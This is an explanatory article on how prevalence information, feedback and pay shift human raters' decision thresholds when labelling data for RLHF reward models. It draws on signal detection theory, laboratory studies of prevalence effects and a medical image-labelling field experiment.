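# How Information and Pay Change the Standards of Human Raters in Preference Data Collection

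## Preference labels and the threshold a rater applies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of what the systems produce. A developer shows a rater two or more outputs for the same prompt, and the rater records which is better, producing a preference label. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these labels to score outputs roughly as the raters would. The developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score highly.

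Each label depends on the rater's sensitivity (how well the rater can tell a good output from a bad one) and threshold (how much evidence of a flaw the rater wants before marking an output down). Psychologists call the threshold the criterion. Sensitivity and threshold can change separately. A rater who hears that nearly all the outputs in a batch are fine, or that the employer docks pay for unfounded complaints, may notice the same problems as before and still mark fewer outputs down.

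### From labels to a reward model

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets it out, every output has a hidden strength s, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

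If we write each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer changed so that it reads a prompt and an output and returns one number. Training adjusts it to make −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) small on average over the labelled pairs. If the model already puts the chosen output two points ahead, that pair adds only 0.13 to the total. If it has the pair the wrong way round by two points, the pair adds 2.13, and the model has much more to correct.

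The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change the result. The chosen output also doesn't have to be good. Lambert notes elsewhere in the book that it is often just the better of the two outputs, and both may be wrong.

Raters give several kinds of label. The simplest is a pairwise choice between A and B. In many projects, raters also indicate how strongly they prefer one output. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that has no tie option. Raters can also score a single output on its own, say from 1 to 5. A harm flag is a yes-or-no label for whether a single output breaks a rule, for instance by giving dangerous advice. The thumbs-down button in a chat product is similar.

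Developers mostly train on comparisons, and most record only which output won, not how strongly the rater preferred it. For Llama 2, however, Meta required a bigger score gap between outputs when the rater had stated a stronger preference. It dropped this for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at larger scale. Developers also use labels on single outputs. An outcome reward model, for example, learns from right-or-wrong marks to estimate the probability that an answer is correct.

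### Signal detection theory

Radar engineers developed much of signal detection theory in the 1940s and early 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it to separate what people can perceive from how readily they report it. The theory assumes that the same evidence can come from either of two categories. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a scowl, which might come from someone who is angry or someone who is not. A rater looking for flawed outputs is right to mark a flawed output or pass a fine one. Passing a flawed output is a miss, and marking a fine one as flawed is a false alarm.

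Suppose each output gives the rater some evidence, x, that it is flawed, such as an odd-looking citation or a calculation step that goes by too fast. Suppose also that x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that its mean is 0 for good outputs and d' for flawed ones, where d' is the rater's sensitivity. The rater flags every output for which x exceeds a threshold t. For a given d', raising t produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

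Where should t go? Let p be the prevalence, the share of outputs that are flawed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output with evidence x is flawed are p/(1−p) multiplied by e^(d'x − d'²/2). The rater should flag as soon as those odds are higher than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for x gives the best threshold:

t = d'/2 + (1/d') ln[ ((1−p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

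A "cost" here is the whole difference between being right and being wrong about an output of that kind, so a lost bonus counts as much as a fine. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the same rule but measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two distributions, which removes the d'/2.

For a rater with d' = 1.5, the table shows misses as a share of flawed outputs and false alarms as a share of good ones.

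| Prevalence of flaws | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Best t | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 77% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.21 | 76% | 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 77% |

In a batch of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, the rater in the middle row catches 24 flawed outputs, misses 76 and wrongly flags 12 good ones. With the threshold left at 0.75, the same rater would catch 77 flawed outputs but wrongly flag 204 good ones, and accuracy would fall from 91% to 77%. A rater paid only for the number of correct answers therefore earns the most by missing about three-quarters of the flawed outputs. A rater who passed the whole batch without reading anything would be 90% accurate, one point below the rater in the middle row.

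Penalizing a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm cancels the nine-to-one odds and returns the threshold to 0.75. This lowers accuracy, which a developer who wants to find rare flaws should accept.

The formula multiplies prevalence by cost, so information and pay can in theory move the threshold equally. Telling an ideal rater that good outputs outnumber flawed ones three to one has the same effect as making a false alarm cost three times as much as a miss. The two can also move the threshold in opposite directions. In an example from Maniscalco and colleagues, one category occurs twice as often as the other, but being right about the rarer one pays three times as much, so the best policy is to favour the rarer one.

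Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people online to judge which of two squares, shown for under a third of a second, held more dots. On some trials, a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be right. On others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one, and points counted towards a bonus. The ideal shift in the threshold for choosing a side is the same in both cases, but the median participant made about three quarters of that shift in response to the information and only about a third in response to the change in pay.

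The side named in the cue was right on only 66% of trials, or about two to one rather than three to one, so people moved their thresholds somewhat too far for the real odds. But they got no feedback from trial to trial and had little reason to doubt the cue.

Locke and Robinson (2021) found a similar figure for pay in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, which reanalysed an experiment where recognising a high tone paid four times as much as recognising a low one. With the midpoint at 0, the ideal threshold was −0.4, and participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, again about a third of the way to the ideal. Psychologists call this tendency to move the threshold less than the ideal amount conservatism, and have proposed many explanations for it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people care about being right for its own sake and are reluctant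 to give up accuracy for points.

How far any of this carries over to someone reading a long answer about tax law is less certain. Nobody needs to believe that such a reader carries a single number around. The equal spread of the two distributions is a simplifying assumption, and sensitivity and threshold are not perfectly independent even with dots: Zheng and colleagues found that measured sensitivity dropped a little when a cue pushed the threshold off centre, probably because a displaced threshold wobbles more from one trial to the next. Still, the theory gives a usable way to tell the two quantities apart. If an analyst knows which outputs are really flawed, the rater's hit rate (the share of flawed outputs flagged) and false-alarm rate are enough to calculate both:

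d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

t = −z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A rater who starts flagging less may have become more lenient or may be seeing better work, so the number of flags alone is not enough to tell which.

### Which labels a threshold affects

If a rater becomes stricter and judges every output half a point worse than last week, their pairwise choices stay the same because the gap between any two outputs does not change. But their absolute scores all fall by half a point, and they flag more outputs as harmful. Some raters are stricter than others for as long as they do the work. Researchers call this tendency severity and can estimate it with statistical models.

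When raters can declare a tie or grade the strength of a preference, they also apply a different kind of threshold, to the size of the gap between the outputs. If a rater wants more evidence before calling either output better, this has no effect on a forced choice, because the stricter standard applies equally to both outputs. But the rater will declare more ties when ties are allowed, and on a graded scale will choose "slightly better" in some cases where they would otherwise have chosen "much better".

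In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build these thresholds into the reward model. They use cut-points to divide the range of possible score differences into intervals, and the rater's label depends, with some noise, on which interval the difference falls into. The interval around zero corresponds to a tie. With a single cut-point at zero, there are no ties or degrees of preference, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

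If a developer discards ties, a rater who declares them more readily can appear to hold a stronger preference, even when the outputs and the rater's opinion of them are the same. Suppose A's true lead in this model is 0.8, so that A wins 69% of forced choices. With tie cut-points at −0.5 and 0.5, the rater picks A in 57% of cases and B in 21%, and calls the rest ties. With cut-points at −1.5 and 1.5, the rater picks A in 33% and B in 9%, and calls more than half ties. Fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the choices that remain after ties are discarded gives an apparent lead of 0.99 with the narrow tie zone and 1.29 with the wide one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the bias in measured preference strength from fitting a model without ties and proposes a correction, though without human-labelled data with ties to test it on.

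A reward model with adjustable cut-points can still perform well when everyone's labels shift together. Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels in their training data by one level. Even when they altered every label, the model's average score on a standard benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 with clean labels, because the cut-points had moved too. A single set of cut-points would help less if only some raters shifted, or if everyone shifted halfway through a project, because it can fit only one set of labeling habits.

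Pairwise choices can also be biased, because a rater's strictness cancels out only if it applies equally to both outputs, and information often affects how the rater judges one more than the other. The dot experiment used a pairwise choice, and its cues worked because they favoured one side. A rater who learns that the left-hand answer comes from the newer model is in much the same position.

The design of the task can also reintroduce the effect of a rater's strictness. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had annotators judge whether each of two responses was correct and say which they preferred. The preference decided the pair only if both responses received the same verdict on correctness. Under a rule like that, a lenient annotator passes both responses, so preference decides the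 pair. A stricter one fails only the weaker response, so correctness decides it, and a very strict one fails both, so preference decides it again.

### Effort, and two meanings of calibration

Pay can change a rater's effort or the threshold the rater applies. Raters who put in more effort read to the end, check calculations and look up citations. This raises d', which can reduce misses and false alarms at once. Pay can also make one kind of mistake cost the rater more than the other, which moves the threshold and reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Many schemes do both, and a change in overall accuracy is not enough to tell which has happened.

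*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) includes a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which effort is the only annotator parameter. The parameter θ represents the annotator's commitment and can be read as a multiplier on the score difference, so the chance of choosing A is σ(θ(r_A − r_B)). At θ = 1 the annotator labels as the ideal model would, and at θ = 0 the labels are random. If A's true score is one point higher, the annotator chooses A 73% of the time at θ = 1 and 62% at θ = 0.5. Lower effort therefore moves every probability towards 50% without favouring either side. A shifted threshold would favour one side, because it would add or subtract a constant inside the brackets.

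Raters also have less incentive to make an effort when flaws are rare. Suppose closer reading raises d' from 1.5 to 2, and the rater always uses the threshold that maximizes accuracy. If half the outputs are flawed, accuracy rises from 77% to 84%. If a tenth are flawed, it rises from 91% to 93%, so the rater earns about a quarter as much extra pay for the same extra work per output.

People who collect labels use the word "calibration" in two senses. One is rater calibration, which means bringing raters' thresholds into line with a written standard or with one another. Lambert seems to mean something like this in describing a typical six-week contract with a data vendor, where the first weeks go to "further calibration" while buyer and vendor settle what they want. *Multimodal RewardBench* calibrated its annotators through its instructions. The annotators disagreed too often at first, and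 a key improvement came from asking them to concentrate on major errors and omissions, which in effect told them how bad a flaw must be before it counts.

A rater's stated confidence has probability calibration if, for example, about 80% of the labels they mark "80% sure" turn out to be right. Zheng and colleagues tested this in a condition where participants were to report high confidence only when they had at least a 75% chance of being correct. The median participant reported high confidence with well under half the evidence required. Feedback and later recalculation can both make stated probabilities more accurate, but neither necessarily changes the point at which a rater flags an output.

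A rater can report well-calibrated probabilities and still apply the wrong threshold. The rater in the middle row of the table is correct on 66% of flags and 92% of passes. If the rater reports exactly those figures as confidence in each kind of label, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if the standard is to catch three flaws in four, the same rater is far too lenient.

### Why systematic error matters

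Random mistakes in labels mostly dilute the training signal, and a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. Systematic mistakes are harder to remove. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, treats them as a problem for training because developers use human judgements directly as the signal that improves the model. The possible sources it lists include raters' individual prior beliefs, limited attention and cognitive biases. It also assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. A rater in that position has weak evidence, which means a low d', and in the threshold formula a low d' gives prevalence and pay more influence over the decision.

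Adding raters does not necessarily catch more flaws. Suppose three raters independently judge every output in a batch where a tenth of the outputs are flawed, each using the threshold that maximises their own accuracy, and the majority decides. Each rater alone misses 76% of the flaws, while the majority misses 86%.

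## Laboratory experiments that change how common the target is

According to the threshold formula, a rater should require more evidence to flag a flaw when flaws become rarer. Psychologists have run many experiments in which the target, the thing people look for, is rare from the start or becomes rare partway through. In most of them, people raise their threshold and miss more targets, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In others, people lower their threshold and start to call things targets that they would not have called targets earlier.

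### Rare targets and wider concepts

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the blue share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there. The students got money or course credit for taking part, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

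Students who saw a steady share of blue dots gave the same answers at the end as at the beginning. Those who saw blue become rare called more in-between dots blue than they had at first. A bluish-purple dot has no objectively correct label, so the team could not calculate d' or a threshold. They report the size of the shift as curves and regression coefficients, which are enough to rank the conditions but do not convert into a percentage of dots that changed label.

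The shift appeared even when the experimenters told students in advance that blue dots would become less common. It was about as large when the share of blue dots dropped all at once as when it fell gradually. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

In another version, with 91 students, some were told to try to label a dot the same way if they saw it again, and some of these were also told that the five most consistent participants would each win $10. Compared with the steady group, the coefficient was 22.0 for students with no special instruction, 27.8 for those only told to be consistent, and 15.3 for those also offered the prize. By this rough measure, the instruction alone did not help, but the instruction and prize together cut the shift by about 30%. The prize was small and few could win it. The students also got no feedback, so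 even those who wanted to be consistent could not check whether they were.

Levari and colleagues got the same result with computer-generated faces, which students judged to be threatening or not, and with short texts. In the text version, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments, each of 5 to 37 words. The team had used scores from online raters to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

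One explanation is that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have seen. A dot in the exact middle of the colour range is bluer than 50% of the dots when half of them are blue, and bluer than 94% when only 6% are. Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965) treats a judgement as a compromise between this rank and the item's position between the two extremes. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract on two repetitions of the colour task, reports that the theory can predict the size of the shift and its course over time. It also describes a task without category labels, in which the colours' perceived similarity changed when 90% of them came from one category. This suggests that the mix of items affects how people see them as well as what they call them.

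### Rare targets and misses

The low-prevalence effect has been studied for longer, often in visual search. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 baggage-screening experiment in which people looked for guns and knives in simulated X-rays. They missed considerably more of them when the share of bags with a weapon dropped from 50% to 2%. Most of the change was in their threshold for reporting a weapon, but people also give up sooner when searching for rare targets.

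Trueblood, Eichbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making*, studied the effect with single images, where there is little to search. Undergraduates, who took part for course credit, sorted photographs of white blood cells into "blast" cells, which are a sign of leukaemia, and others. Three specialists supplied the correct labels. The students received feedback during practice but not in the main part, where they were told before every block what share of the cells would be blasts. For 39 students the share varied between 25%, 50% and 75%. Another 57 began with two blocks at 50% and then did twelve blocks at either 10% or 90%. Students missed more of the blasts when blasts were rarer and raised false alarms more often when blasts were more common.

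At 10% prevalence the students missed about half the blasts, far fewer than someone trying to get the most answers right should have missed. *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2022), a set of slides on this work, reports that the second group's accuracy in the 50% blocks was 68%, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.94. With that d', the threshold that maximizes accuracy at 10% prevalence misses about 97% of the blasts. The students therefore shifted their threshold in the direction the formula predicts, but by much less.

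Trueblood's team also tested 19 laboratory professionals, but only at 50% and 90% prevalence. They too raised more false alarms when blasts were common, but apparently for a different reason. The team fitted a diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "blast" or "not blast". Prevalence can move the starting point closer to one boundary, so that the person needs less evidence for that answer. It can also change how the person reads the image, so that the same cell gives more evidence for "blast". The students mostly showed the first bias and the professionals the second. Signal detection theory cannot separate the two, because both look like a shifted threshold. If the professionals' pattern holds for experienced raters of text, reminding them not to lean towards the common answer may do little, since the outputs will actually seem better or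 worse to them.

### Majority votes

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the students' answers to see whether majority votes reduce these errors. For each image they drew up to seven judgements at random and took the majority label. In most conditions, majority labels had fewer misses and false alarms than a single student's labels. But misses at 10% prevalence and false alarms at 90% became more frequent as the number of voters grew.

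The reason is that at 10% prevalence the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. Suppose three people look at the same blast, and each independently recognizes it with probability p. The majority gets it right if all three do, or if exactly two do:

P(majority correct) = p³ + 3p²(1−p)

With p = 0.489 this gives 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484, so a three-person majority vote misses 51.6% of blasts, compared with 51.1% for one person. Seven voters would miss 52.4%. The increase is small because 51.1% is close to half. A majority vote amplifies whichever response to an item is more common. If each person missed 60% of blasts, three voters would miss 65% and seven would miss 71%, while if each missed 40%, three would miss 35% and seven would miss 29%.

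In the formula, all blasts are equally hard to recognize, but real blasts vary in difficulty. Extra votes help on an easy blast that most students recognize, even at 10% prevalence, but they make a miss more likely on a hard one. Extra votes therefore do the most harm on borderline items, which are presumably the ones a developer most wants to get right.

### Feedback and the direction of the shift

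Feedback may explain why the students looking for blue dots lowered their threshold while the students looking for blasts raised theirs. Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot task online with 51 people, who did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people became less likely to call a given dot blue when they had feedback, and more likely when they didn't, as Levari's students had. The same thing happened with rounded and bumpy shapes, except that people who had just finished the feedback version showed no shift in the version without it.

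Lyu and colleagues propose that feedback lets people see which kind of mistake they are making. The rater from the previous section has a d' of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.75. At 50% prevalence, half of this rater's errors are false alarms. At 10% prevalence, with the same threshold, 90% are, because non-targets now outnumber targets nine to one. A person who sees this will probably flag fewer items. Without feedback, in their account, people know only how often they have said "yes". When that becomes rare, they may suspect that they have grown too strict and start saying "yes" more.

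Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested this on a much larger scale with DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. Over six days, 803 people from 78 countries judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each contest had 80 images, of which either 20% or 50% were melanomas, and participants did not know the share. Some contests gave full feedback and others gave none. With feedback, thresholds were clearly higher at 20% than at 50%. Without feedback, they were slightly lower at 20% (0.31 against 0.34, measured from the midpoint), a difference easily explained by chance.

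A contest with feedback also changed how people judged the next one. People wanted more evidence before saying "melanoma" after a contest with few melanomas, and less after one with many, whether or not the next contest gave feedback. Contests without feedback had no reliable effect on judgments in the next one. The effects were modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, but Wolfe found no sign that they faded over the next 80 images or over gaps of hours and days. He compares them to education, because people seem to learn from the feedback how often to say "melanoma".

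Early training is a possible way to reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most laboratory attempts to eliminate the effect failed, but an initial burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help when people moved on to rare targets without feedback. Epping and colleagues later ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs that varied the share of targets among the items with feedback.

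But feedback cannot be the only cause, because Trueblood's students had none in the main part and still missed more blasts when blasts were rare. They had been told the share of blasts, and Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) argue in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that this has the same effect as feedback. The 25 novices and 21 medical professionals in their own study were not told the share. When it fell from 50% to 20%, both groups raised their thresholds if they got feedback but changed them little if they did not. The professionals shifted less than the novices, perhaps because experience had already given them an idea of how common blasts are.

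Levari's forewarned students knew that blue dots would become rarer, but not by how much, and they still widened their idea of blue. Their task also had no clear right answer, since viewers decide for themselves where purple ends, whereas specialists can say whether a cell is a blast. In their review, Lyu and colleagues say that concept change is most reliable when people have no feedback, do not know how common the target is and have no clear standard to judge by, although they note that no study has systematically compared clear and unclear standards.

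Expertise may also affect how people respond to a rare target. In *Hip fracture or not?*, a study of medical practitioners diagnosing fractures, experts raised their threshold when fractures were rare while novices lowered it.

### Security professionals and fake IDs

Professional experience gives less protection against the effects of how common the target is than one might expect. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) ran three experiments in which people judged whether a face and the photograph on an identity document showed the same person. Fakes made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the 100 pairs. Most members of the public received $6 for taking part, and professionals, including police officers, security guards and bar staff, received $20 to $30. The two larger experiments had 704 and 1,462 participants.

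People accepted a larger share of fakes when fakes were rare, and rejected a larger share of genuine documents when those were rare. The effect was about as large in professionals as in everyone else. Feedback increased this shift in threshold, including feedback that asked people to look at a pair again and consider the differences. In the third experiment, neither years on the job nor days of training predicted how many fakes a professional accepted. Professionals who used digital aids at work accepted about 12 percentage points more of the fakes, but they may differ from other professionals in other ways.

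In all three experiments, participants were also worse at telling fake documents from genuine ones (d' was lower) when 10% of the documents were fake than when half were. The extra misses therefore did not come from a shifted threshold alone, and a developer who corrected only for that shift would fix only part of the problem.

### Changing the odds or changing the payoffs

All these experiments changed how common the target was. Making one kind of correct answer worth more should have the same effect on an ideal rater, and from the late 1990s the psychologists Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil compared the two. In their experiments, people learned from feedback to sort simple stimuli into two overlapping categories. In some conditions one category was more common. In others the categories were equally common, but correct answers for one of them earned more points. The experimenters could set the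 frequencies and points so that the best threshold was the same in both cases. People generally came closer to that threshold when the frequencies differed than when the points did.

Maddox and Bohil's explanation, which Zheng and colleagues also suggest, is that people care about being right as well as about earning points. The same threshold maximizes both accuracy and points when one category is just more common, but when one category pays more, the threshold that earns the most points is not the one that gets the most answers right. Suppose d' is 1, the categories are equally common, and a correct answer is worth three points for one category and one point for the other.

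| Share of the ideal shift made | Answers correct | Points per item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 1.38 |
| One third | 68% | 1.49 |
| All | 61% | 1.55 |

Shifting all the way to the standard that earns the most points lowers accuracy by eight percentage points. Shifting a third of the way, roughly where people in the dot-counting experiment stopped, lowers accuracy by only one percentage point and still earns 60% of the extra points. People who care even a little about being right therefore have good reason to stop early. Even people who care only about points gain little from the last part of the shift and may never notice that gain.

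According to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, people often underuse odds that they read in a summary, and respond more to the odds when they encounter the categories in those proportions.

Under the formula, people with a low d' should shift their thresholds the most. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, 234 people tried to recognize items they had seen before, with an average d' of only 0.15. They would have done best to give nearly the same answer every time. They moved their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough to eliminate the errors that mattered most, and feedback after each answer helped only somewhat. A rater who can barely judge an output may therefore rely less on the odds and the pay than the formula implies.

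### Rating text

Only the ethics-board study used text, and its longest item was 37 words. None of the experiments used preference pairs. Their results apply most directly to harm flags, ratings of single outputs and declarations of a tie, where a rater's strictness matters most. Someone reading a long answer can also miss a flaw by skimming or stopping early, which can't happen when the task is to look at a dot for half a second. Almost no participants earned more for each correct label, so the sizes of the shifts are a poor guide to what paid raters would do.

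The direction of the shift is more likely to carry over, and it should depend on the task. A rater who flags offensive replies under a loosely worded rule, with no feedback, is in much the same position as Levari's students, and may begin to flag mild replies as the model improves and clearly offensive ones become rare. A rater who checks arithmetic and regularly learns which answers were wrong is closer to the people looking for melanomas, and will probably miss more errors as they become rare. A rater who is told that 90% of the batch is fine may also miss more errors.

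The difference can be large for a developer tracking progress. Suppose the share of flawed outputs falls from 50% to 10%, and raters have a d' of 1.5. If they keep their threshold at 0.75, they flag 50% of outputs before the improvement and 28% after it. If they lower the threshold to 0.5 as flaws become rare, they flag 36%, and the model seems to have improved less than it has. If they raise it to 2.21, the value that maximizes accuracy, they flag 4%, and the model looks better than it is.

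## A medical labelling platform that changed its feedback items

Outside the laboratory, raters seldom learn whether they were right, because most of the items they label have no known answer yet. The usual exception is gold items, which have known answers and which projects mix into the rest of the work to check their raters. Many projects also show raters these answers. If raters learn from this feedback how common flaws are, the choice of gold items also influences the threshold they apply to everything else.

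Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, where 290 contestants looked for blasts among photographs of white blood cells, as Trueblood's students had done. A third of the images were gold items with feedback. The rest had no feedback, and blasts always made up 20% of them. The team knew the correct answers for these images too, so it could count the errors.

The team randomly assigned the app's users to four groups. In each group, 67 to 75 people labelled enough images to be included in the analysis. In two groups, 20% of the gold items were blasts, the same share as in the rest of the stream, and in the other two, 50% were. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other used a slider to state how likely it was that the image showed a blast. Raising the share of blasts among gold items to 50% raised their share among all images only from 20% to 30%,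 but users saw the right answers only for the gold items, half of which were blasts.

To qualify for a prize, a contestant had to label at least 200 images, and only the gold items counted towards the ranking. Each contest paid a total of $125, from $30 for first place down to $1 for eighth to twelfth place. Money may not have been the main attraction, though. In Wolfe's study on the same app, 518 of the 803 participants said they were there to improve their skills and 248 to earn money.

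### Scoring stated probabilities

The yes/no groups were ranked by accuracy, which is easy to calculate. A stated probability of 30% is neither right nor wrong, so the other groups needed a scoring rule. The team used a version of the quadratic rule, which Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give as

score = 1 − (y − x)²

where y is the stated probability and x is 1 if the image shows a blast and 0 if it doesn't. If a contestant really believes that the probability is p, the expected score for stating y is

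1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)²

Only the last term depends on y, and the expected score is highest when y equals p. A contestant who believes the chance of a blast is 30% can expect a score of 0.79 for answering 30%, 0.75 for answering 50% and 0.70 for answering 0%.

If a project paid money in proportion to this score, cautious people might still hedge, because an answer of 50% guarantees a score of 0.75 whatever the image shows. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) solves this with a lottery. A person wins a fixed prize if their squared error is smaller than a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. The score is then the chance of winning the larger prize, which everyone wants to maximize, however they feel about risk. DiagnosUs used this binarized form of the quadratic rule to calculate scores.

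However, the contest paid people by rank, which weakens the incentive to be honest. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest and only the better score wins, the first forecaster wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead stated a probability above 90%, she would win whenever it happened. A DiagnosUs contestant's average covered at least about 67 gold items, so a single bold answer mattered much less. But a contestant in thirtieth place had nothing to lose by giving bold answers on many of them.

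People may also misunderstand the rule. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson gave people a probability and asked them to report it. They found error rates above 40% when they fully explained the binarized rule's incentives. The probabilities from DiagnosUs are therefore best treated as useful, though they may need correcting.

### Misses and false alarms

When 20% of the gold items were blasts, contestants missed 35–40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and mistook 10–15% of the other cells for blasts. The rates were similar for yes/no answers and for stated probabilities, counting any probability above 50% as a yes. They correspond to a d' of about 1.5 and a threshold of about 1.15. With that d', a threshold of 1.67 would give the most correct answers, but contestants would then miss 57% of the blasts. Like the students in the laboratory, the contestants leaned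 towards the common answer less than an ideal rater would.

With balanced gold items, contestants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, and the two error rates came much closer together. In a stream like this one, with 150 blasts and 600 other cells, the error rates at 20% blasts amount to roughly 56 misses and 75 false alarms. A contestant with the same d' and a threshold of 0.75, the best one for an even mix, would make 34 misses and 136 false alarms. Each extra blast caught would add nearly three false alarms, so the change would make the labels worse overall if both errors were equally bad.

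Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested the mix of gold items in an earlier text task. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, they paid online workers 20 cents to sort 25 product search results into four categories. About 83% of the results belonged in "Not Matching". Individual workers were most accurate (79%) when the gold items had a similar mix, and were 75% accurate with the most even mix. But majority votes were more accurate with the most even mix, at 88% against 85%. The even mix may have kept workers from sharing a lean towards "Not Matching", which a majority vote cannot correct. Only 25 workers passed the training with the even mix and 17 with the similar one, so the difference in majority-vote accuracy could be due to chance.

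Epping and colleagues also combined answers by averaging nine drawn at random for each image. For yes/no answers, the average is the share that were yes. The table gives results for gold items at 20%, including the corrections described below.

| Label | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected probability | about 58% | about 3% |
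| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, probability | between 9% and 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected, then the average corrected | about 9% | about 3% |

Stating probabilities didn't make individuals more accurate, but it did make the crowd's combined labels more accurate. Suppose four of nine people are 85% sure that an image shows a blast, and the other five put the chance at 40%. A yes/no vote would be five to four against a blast, but the average probability is 60%. An earlier study by the same team, *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments* (2023), found this advantage even though workers had no feedback or leaderboard during the main task. Its 400 online workers were right 66% of the time with either kind of answer, but crowd labels were 83% accurate with yes/no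 answers and 88% accurate with probabilities.

### Correcting the probabilities

If people's stated probabilities are wrong in a consistent way, gold items can show how to correct them. Epping and colleagues used a linear-in-log-odds correction, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes as a widely used remedy for distorted forecasts. It turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f:

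ln( f / (1 − f) ) = α ln( p / (1 − p) ) + β

An α above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, and one below 1 pulls them towards it. A positive β raises every probability, and a negative β lowers it. The team chose the α and β that best fitted the gold items' known answers, then applied them to the other images.

Suppose α is 3, β is 2.8, and the crowd's average for an image is 36%. The log-odds of 36% are −0.575. Multiplying by 3 and adding 2.8 gives 1.07, a probability of about 75%. An average of 10% becomes 2%. With these values, every average above 28% ends up above 50%, so for a yes/no decision the correction lowers the cut-off from 50% to 28%. The order of the images stays the same, so in signal detection terms the correction changes the crowd's threshold but not its sensitivity.

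When the team corrected each person's answers separately, individual misses at 20% feedback rose from 35–40% to about 58%. The correction seems to have worked as intended, by turning each person's answers into realistic estimates for a stream where blasts are uncommon. An ideal rater with a d' of 1.5 would miss 57% of the blasts and raise false alarms on 5% of the other cells, close to the 58% and 3% that the team found. The correction also raised individual accuracy from about 82% to 86%. The team warns that this kind of correction can be unstable, and a contestant who labelled only 200 images would have seen about 13 gold blasts, but instability may not be the main reason misses rose.

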